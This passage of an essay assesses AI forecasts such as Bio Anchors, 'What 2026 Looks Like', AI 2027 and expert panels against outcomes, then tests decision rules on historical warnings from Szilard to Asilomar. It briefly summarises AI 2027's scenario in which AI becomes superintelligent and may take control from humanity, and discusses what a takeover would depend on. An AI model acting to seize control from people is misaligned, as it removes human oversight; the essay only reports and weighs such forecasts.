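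AGI hasn't arrived, so we can't yet judge that date, but we can check the numbers behind it. Alexander checked them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* in February 2026, using John Crox's comparison with data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, which few people expected at the time. The large error was about algorithms, which determine how much a developer gets out of each unit of computing power. Cotra expected them to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about 3 times as efficient each year.

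To see roughly how much this matters, suppose that growth stays constant and that AI needs a trillion times as much effective computing power as it had in 2020, roughly the gap Alexander mentions. Effective computing power means the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra's total of 3.6 implies that the amount of computing grows about 2.8-fold a year.

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Years needed |
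|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| Actual growth in computing, Cotra's algorithms | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Cotra's computing, actual progress in algorithms | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| Both actual figures | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithms accounts for nine of the ten years between the first row and the last. Cotra's full model gives later dates than this sketch, but it is just as sensitive to its inputs. When Crox put the actual figures into an updated version of the model by Tom Davidson, its estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

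Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to about 32 months because she thought progress would be harder on a broad task than on a narrow test. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers still have easy improvements to find, than on tasks they have nearly solved. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model.

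Some critics noticed the weak point early. A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's seemingly elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, such as the one about algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said in 2022 that algorithms would probably improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

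Bio Anchors shows both the value and the limits of a reasoned argument. Cotra identified the main cause of progress, more computing power, when many people doubted that it would be enough. Her report was a good guide to which trends to watch, but anyone who used it to plan a career around the 2050s would have had a serious problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method and expected an earlier date, partly because he thought researchers would find a new approach if the existing one was too slow. He looks right about the date, although researchers haven't needed a new approach so far.

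### What 2026 looked like from 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story about the next five years of AI. He began with the present, wrote what seemed the most plausible next year, and then continued from there as if that year had really happened. In early 2025 a reader picked out 35 predictions for the first three years and graded them:

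| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Over half of Kokotajlo's predictions came true, although the share fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. For 2024, Kokotajlo expected the largest training run to use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which was close to the actual figure. The grader considered every failed prediction at least somewhat speculative, so Kokotajlo hadn't missed anything obvious. But the grader spent only about an hour on the task, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after discussing them with Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Kokotajlo's next scenario.

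Kokotajlo went through the whole essay in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen that developers would move from making models bigger to letting them work for longer before answering, and that AI assistants would become useful around 2026. He had also expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots by then, which was too low. He said he made these predictions by asking what the obvious next step would be, and that he had been lucky to get so many of the years right.

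He was wrong about other things. He expected governments and parties to use AI for propaganda on such a scale that liberals and conservatives would end up with separate versions of the internet. He thought new chip factories would open sooner than they did. He also expected developers to train AI agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research. These errors fit the pattern in older forecasts, which were more accurate about what a technology could do than about how it would change society.

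Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so we can't calculate a Brier score or tell how confident he was. But the essay contains detailed and mostly successful predictions about the same technology, and the engineer in our example has no such record. Under the proportional rule, the essay should add some weight to another forecast he makes a few years ahead.

### Grading AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and several others published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their scenario, AI takes over the programming work at a leading company in early 2027, becomes superintelligent by the end of that year, and may then take control from humanity. They included many numbers so that people could check the scenario against events.

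In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project compared actual AI progress with its scenario and concluded that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, it had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

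The overall figure depends on how one averages. The authors averaged over categories such as computing power and revenue, which gave between 58% and 66%. The mean of the individual predictions would have been 75%, and the median 84%. They chose the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than what AI could do. One measure, the length of programming tasks that AI could complete, had two possible grades because it was growing at 104% of the pace in their original model but only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

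In August 2026 the authors put the pace of AI progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's, and used 75% to work out new dates. Progress may well have sped up, but they had also changed what they counted, dropping some older predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been especially slow. At 75% of the predicted pace, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI by mid-2027. At 60%, this would happen in early 2028.

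They also reported some clear failures. In the scenario, the Chinese government had brought its AI companies together by mid-2026 and was putting enormous resources into the project, which hadn't happened. The race between American companies was also closer than they had expected.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but the events it described were mostly happening in about the right order. A reader who had dismissed it as science fiction would have been less well prepared for 2026 than one who had believed it but assumed each step would take a third longer. However, its authors are assessing their own predictions, and several of the successful ones were easy. They admit that one passage about how companies train models was already true when they published it.

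### Forecasts one year ahead

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Most had some experience of working on or studying AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks (RE-Bench, where 1 matches a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
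| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These people expected rapid progress and predicted test scores fairly accurately, but even they underestimated revenue by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Many had doubted that AI could give much practical help to people without expert training.

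In the survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Some people who think AGI is decades away expect test scores to rise as quickly as others do, but they doubt that the tests measure what matters.

Cotra came third out of the 421, four years after publishing a forecast that now looks about twenty years too late. Although she is skilled at one-year forecasts, progress in 2026 still surprised her. In January she made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and in August she judged that it was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. By then AI had earned a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad.

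### A panel that keeps answering

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a larger panel every month, with a wider range of experts than the tournament had. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, describes the panel as an attempt to record what experts and the public believe about AI and why. The survey reported in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covered 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy institutes, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

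Experts in AI have also underestimated its progress. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. That matched the forecast for 2030, but the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

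In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040. Panellists used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, superforecasters' ratings rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's hardly changed.

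Superforecasters now expect some milestones earlier than the experts do. If a majority of the panel ever agrees that AGI exists, the median superforecaster expects this in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. The panel also forecast METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, AI can complete with 80% success. Superforecasters expected it to reach eight hours by 2028 and experts by 2030. (METR also publishes figures for 50% success, which are much longer, so the two can't be compared.)

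This is encouraging for people who trust forecasters with a track record, since good forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes. But revising a forecast is most useful when there is still time to act on it. An official who followed the superforecasters from 2022 to 2026 would have ended up with a view of AI progress close to the experts', but would have started preparing later.

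Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. They expected the 80% measure to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR reported a result of three hours and six minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

### Which forecasts people remember

Many people were writing about the future of AI in 2021, and Kokotajlo's essay is probably famous in large part because it came true. *Introducing AI 2027* says of it, "He got it all right", before admitting several errors. We hear far less about equally detailed stories that turned out to be wrong, so his success makes such stories seem more reliable than they usually are.

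Someone could easily compile a list of failed forecasts to set against the successes that Kokotajlo's admirers cite. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it considers the loudest predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their boldness are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

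It is fairer to judge forecasts that were prominent before anyone knew the results. Bio Anchors was too slow and *AI 2027* has so far been too fast. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, four as undecided and one, that freely available models would fall far behind, as clearly wrong. These few forecasts were more accurate about what would drive progress than about when it would happen.

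Kokotajlo told Collier that "sensible moderates" had done badly over the past decade, while people who expected too much from AI were a small minority of those who got it wrong. The tournament, Steinhardt's contest and LEAP mostly support him on the pace of progress, but none of them shows that the boldest forecasters are right about everything else.

### From progress to catastrophe

By Bayes' rule, a successful prediction helps us choose between two views only if it was more likely under one than the other. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 questions about the nearer future, so the outcomes will be weak evidence about who is right about extinction.

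Kokotajlo makes a related point about his own record. His 2021 essay had to predict the path from programs that complete text to chatbots and then to agents. *AI 2027* covers less time but more technological change, including systems that keep learning and AI that rapidly improves itself. Asked how much the essay's success should increase people's trust in *AI 2027*, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." His correct predictions are also mostly about what AI can do. A takeover would depend as well on AI systems' goals, whether people notice in time and who would win a conflict, and he has little record on these.

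Past success at forecasting AI progress can still matter indirectly. Someone who thought AI catastrophe was unlikely only because AGI was a century away should be more worried after the last four years. Those years give much less reason to change the view that people would keep control of AGI whenever it arrived.

A tournament question that resolves in 2030 could be more decisive. It asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance, compared with the experts' 9%. If he does say so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, because both groups thought that outcome likely.

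## Decisions taken on an argument before there was a record

We can't yet tell whether it was wise to act on AI forecasts, but people acted on arguments about other distant dangers long enough ago for us to see the results. We can also work out what people following the strict, proportional or public-policy rule would have done at the time.

### Szilard and the chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in a speech that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) points out that this was a fair comment on the experiments he was describing, in which physicists fired protons at atoms and spent far more energy than they released. The historian John Jenkin suspects that Rutherford was also deliberately playing down atomic energy because he feared the weapons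 it might make possible.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had recently fled Nazi Germany, thought of another way that same month. A nucleus repels protons but not neutrons, which have no electric charge. If an atom could absorb one neutron and release two, each of those could make another atom do the same. After 80 rounds, one neutron would have become 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

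Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved like this. On his blog, Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein examines the patent Szilard filed in 1934 and finds a good idea surrounded by mistakes. Szilard's main example relied on pairs of neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed, and another of his reactions would have used up energy. Wellerstein thinks it was completely reasonable to ignore the patent at the time. One reader objects that this is too harsh, since Rutherford had suggested in 1920 that such pairs might exist.

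Szilard had filed 29 patents in Berlin, but according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he was relatively unknown among nuclear physicists and found little support. All three rules would have allowed officials to turn him down. Doing so may not have done much harm, because Szilard planned to start his search with elements far from uranium, as Wellerstein says in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*.

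The case became much stronger in December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons could split uranium. By March 1939 teams in New York and Paris had shown that splitting uranium released more neutrons, and the New York physicists estimated about two for each one absorbed. Szilard had borrowed money to pay for his experiment. A chain reaction now looked possible, but many physicists still doubted that anyone could build a bomb. *Scientists with a secret*, by Weart, quotes Szilard's recollection that he and the physicist Enrico Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

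Szilard asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing their results. Many agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, partly because they thought a bomb was many years away and partly because they feared rivals would publish first. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard for an AI safety institute, Joliot's publication prompted several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes.

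Szilard then needed about $35,000 for uranium and graphite, but the American army and navy both refused to pay. He helped Albert Einstein write a letter to President Roosevelt, who set up a committee and, the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reports, provided $6,000. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) reports that the government spent only $15 million over the next three years, but a total of $1.83 billion by August 1945. Wellerstein doubts that the letter made the bomb arrive any sooner. He thinks the turning point was a British report of 1941, which convinced American science administrators that a bomb was practical.

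The British report was much more accurate about physics than about costs. It estimated that a plant that could make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million, less than a fortieth of what the Americans eventually paid. Its estimate of the bomb's power was too low by a factor of about four, which Ord considers close enough for planning.

The $6,000 was a sensible sum under the proportional rule, provided we count the laboratory results as well as Szilard's own record. The later increases also followed new evidence. Szilard forecast the technology much better than he forecast who would use it. He was right that a bomb was possible, but the German bomb he feared never came because Germany's programme fell far behind. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan, killing about 140,000 people in Hiroshima within five months and about 60% as many in Nagasaki. Szilard had petitioned against using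 the bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender on clearly stated terms.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Rowland and Molina (1975), in *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment*, note that these gases hardly react with anything or dissolve in water. Nothing near the ground removes them, so they last for decades and drift upwards until strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine (Cl) then reacts with ozone (O₃) and with single oxygen atoms (O):

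Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so it can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

Chemists could test these reactions in the laboratory, and others had already found CFCs in the air, but nobody had seen the ozone layer get thinner. Rowland had spent most of his career on radioactive isotopes, and Molina had only recently joined his group, so neither had a record of forecasting changes in the atmosphere. OpenMind's *Whatever Happened to… the Ozone Layer Hole?* (2020) reports that a senior chemist at the manufacturer DuPont called the theory "a load of rubbish". When manufacturers complained that there was no proof, Rowland replied that they had no data for their own hypothesis that releasing CFCs was safe.

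In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence strongly supported the theory that CFCs destroy ozone. History of Information gives a projection from that period that the world would lose 5% to 7% of its ozone by 1995 and 30% to 50% by 2050 if CFC production grew by 10% a year until 1990 and then levelled off. The United States, Canada and Norway banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Western Oregon University's *International Agreements on CFC Usage* notes that there was still no experimental evidence of ozone loss at the time.

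The ban on CFCs in spray cans was fairly cheap. Spray cans accounted for about half of the world's CFC use in 1974, and some manufacturers were already switching to other propellants. Governments did not extend the ban to refrigerators, since replacing the gas in them would have been harder.

Over the next few years the forecast seemed to weaken, as American scientific panels lowered their estimate of the eventual ozone loss from more than 16% in 1979 to less than 5% in 1984. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third in spring. Nobody had predicted this hole, because the models left out reactions on the surface of icy clouds. Rowland and Molina had identified the right cause, but the first severe damage came sooner than expected and in a different place.

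In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to freeze and then halve their use of the main CFCs. They later agreed to phase out these chemicals entirely. The amount of CFCs in the air is now falling, and the ozone hole has stopped growing.

A government that demanded a forecasting record from Rowland and Molina would have waited until at least 1985. That delay would have had lasting effects, because if a gas survives for 100 years on average, about 61% of it is still in the air 50 years after its release. A supporter of the proportional rule could have accepted the 1978 ban, since the theory had passed laboratory tests. The ban also comes close to satisfying the public-policy rule, because officials could explain the danger to the people they restricted without relying on anyone's personal guess.

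### Early projections of global warming

Scientists had known from laboratory measurements since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide absorbs heat. By 1970 they were using computer models to project how much the planet would warm, but these models had no forecasting record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, later assessed how accurate the projections had been.

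They searched for old papers that projected both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, and added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). This gave them 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each with measured temperatures from its publication until 2017, or until the projection ended. They counted a projection as consistent with the measurements if the difference between the two was within the 95% margin of error.

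By this test, 10 of the 17 were consistent. Four projected too much warming and three too little. But a model can get the physics right and still give the wrong temperature if people emit more or less than its makers assumed. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of extra heating, which climate scientists call forcing and measure in watts per square metre:

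warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing.

This measure divides the change in temperature by the change in forcing, then multiplies by 3.7, the forcing in watts per square metre from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. For example, if forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre and the temperature by 0.5°C, the result is 1.85°C. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements.

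They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. If the world warms by 0.2°C per decade and a model projects 0.25°C, its error is a quarter of the error from predicting no change, so its skill is 0.75. These are some of the scores:

| Projection | Skill on temperature | Skill on warming for a given forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
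| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Hansen, 1981, first scenario | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Average of all 17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

James Hansen of NASA presented the 1988 projection to the US Congress. Critics still cite its middle scenario, which overestimated warming by about 54%. Much of the error came from assuming that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Corrected for that assumption (1.54 divided by 1.27), the scenario overestimated warming for a given forcing by roughly 21%, which is within the margin of error.

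Other projections succeeded partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the time it takes to heat the oceans, which made their projected warming too fast. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow, and the two errors largely cancelled out. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concludes that current models probably get things right "for mostly the right reasons". The second test supports this, though its margins of error are wide for some of the older models.

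The 17 projections also provide fewer than 17 independent tests, because they come from 14 publications and Hansen's group made five of the projections. Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the evaluation, works at the NASA institute where Hansen made his. But the evaluation's data and code are public, so critics can check the result.

When Hansen spoke to Congress, even the oldest of these projections was only 18 years old. Natural ups and downs in temperature can hide a slow trend, so officials who wanted a strong record would have had to wait much longer. Annual global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1988 and 2019. The proportional rule could have justified earlier limits on emissions, because the physics behind the models was well tested. How strict the limits should have been also depended on the damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions,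 neither of which can be determined from a good temperature forecast alone.

### The famines Paul Ehrlich expected

In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years, and Ehrlich thought farmers couldn't keep up. India had recently needed huge shipments of American grain after two bad harvests.

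Ehrlich was roughly right about population, which doubled in about 43 years, but world grain production more than doubled over the same period. Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, many of them because of war and government policy. Ehrlich was an expert on butterflies with no record of forecasting harvests, and there was already evidence against his forecast when *The Population Bomb* appeared. Farmers in India and Pakistan were planting new high-yield wheat, and India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

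Ehrlich argued that the United States should have pressed India to sterilise all men with three or more children. During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, officials sterilised about eight million people in a single year, many of them under threat or by force. It isn't clear how much Ehrlich contributed to this. India had started its family planning programme in 1952, and American officials were already pressing it to control its population before his book came out. But many influential people shared his forecast, and it made coercion seem necessary.

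In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals and bet $1,000 that their combined inflation-adjusted price would rise over ten years. All five became cheaper, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Simon deserves credit for betting against popular opinion, but he was also lucky with the dates. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them.

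Ehrlich later defended his book by saying it had alerted people to a real problem. A warning can prevent the disaster it predicts, which makes some failed forecasts hard to judge. But the new wheat was already spreading before his warning could have had much effect.

Under the proportional rule, officials would have avoided this mistake if they had looked at the record of food production as well as population. The public-policy rule would have given them an even stronger reason to refuse, because few policies burden people more than forced sterilisation.

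### Machines that copy themselves

The engineer Eric Drexler described a different danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He expected people to build molecule-sized machines that could assemble almost anything, including copies of themselves. If one escaped, and it and each of its copies made another every 1,000 seconds, there would be 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, after ten hours. Within two days, given enough material, they would weigh more than the Earth. People called this the "grey goo" scenario.

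The arithmetic is correct, and living cells show that tiny machines can copy themselves. But nobody had built an artificial machine that could copy itself from whatever material it found. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's assemblers were impossible because the parts needed to hold single atoms would be too bulky and too sticky. Drexler disagreed, and neither could settle the matter with an experiment.

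In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up research that might lead to self-replicating machines, but governments didn't follow his advice. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would build them in the foreseeable future, and paid more attention to whether tiny manufactured particles were toxic. Drexler argued that year that useful molecular factories wouldn't need to copy themselves. Forty years after his book, nobody has built the machine he described.

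Anyone following any of the three rules would have rejected Joy's proposal, and so far that looks right. A few studies and voluntary guidelines cost little, while giving up the research could have held back useful work in chemistry and medicine.

### The precautions agreed at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. Because the virus caused tumours in laboratory rodents, colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop certain kinds of work until they understood the risks.

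About 140 leading experts on DNA met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to continue research on altered organisms. They had no record of predicting accidents with these organisms, because none had happened. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments in ordinary laboratories, but riskier ones required sealed facilities or weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. They would put off the most dangerous experiments.

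In 1976, the US government turned these recommendations into rules for the research it funded. Some scientists lost months or years waiting for suitable laboratories, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of Harvard's work for about seven months. Meanwhile, researchers tested the danger directly. In one experiment, bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus proved far less infectious than the virus itself. The government began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Bacteria were already producing human insulin, which went on sale in 1982.

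James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 appeal but soon decided that the alarm was unjustified. He may have been right about the danger, but nobody knew that in 1974. Under the cost-loss rule, even a small chance of an epidemic justified a delay of a year or two. The case for delay was stronger because the precautions were easy to undo and scientists used the time to find out whether they were necessary.

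### What separates the successes from the failures

The table applies each rule to a decision from each case. In the first column of answers, only a person's own forecasting record counts. In the second, the tests a theory has passed also count.

| Decision | Strict rule, personal records only | Proportional rule, counting theories | Public-policy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund uranium research, 1939 | No | Yes, a little | Allows it |
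| Ban CFCs in spray cans, 1978 | No | Yes | Probably allows it |
| Limit carbon emissions, 1988 | No | Yes, to some extent | Probably allows it |
| Force people to have fewer children, 1970s | No | No | Forbids it |
| Give up research on molecular machines, 2000 | No | No | Forbids a legal ban |
| Take precautions with altered DNA, 1975 | No | Perhaps, if cheap | Allows voluntary ones |

The strict rule would have ruled out action in every case, so it does well only when the danger doesn't come. The proportional rule does much better if it counts theories as evidence. Before people acted on uranium, ozone and the climate, somebody had measured the most important step in the argument: the neutrons that uranium releases, the reaction of chlorine with ozone, and the heat that carbon dioxide absorbs. Nobody had built Drexler's machine, and harvests were rising, contrary to Ehrlich's forecast.

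The good forecasts in these cases can't be neatly separated from the bad ones by whether they relied on a tested mechanism or extended a trend. Ehrlich, a biologist, had a mechanism, since animal populations do outgrow their food, but he underestimated how quickly farmers could grow more. Drexler's scenario didn't depend on a trend. It most resembles Szilard's idea of 1934, since both rested on correct arithmetic about something that doubles and both lacked an essential part. Hahn and Strassmann happened to find Szilard's missing part within five years. Someone comparing the two arguments without knowing of that discovery would have had little reason to trust Szilard's more.

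The public-policy rule can also fail. Early in 1939, before anyone had measured the neutrons from uranium, it would have stopped a government from forcing physicists to keep their work secret. Yet the results they published helped start several weapons programmes. Deciding by the stakes isn't safe either. Fear of a German bomb led the United States to build its own, but Germany never built one.

The pattern of measured steps rests on only six cases, and anyone looking for it already knows how they ended. All six are famous, partly because of how they ended, so they show that every rule can fail but not how often. To learn how often, researchers would have to collect all the serious warnings from a given year, say 1970, including the forgotten ones, before looking up what happened.
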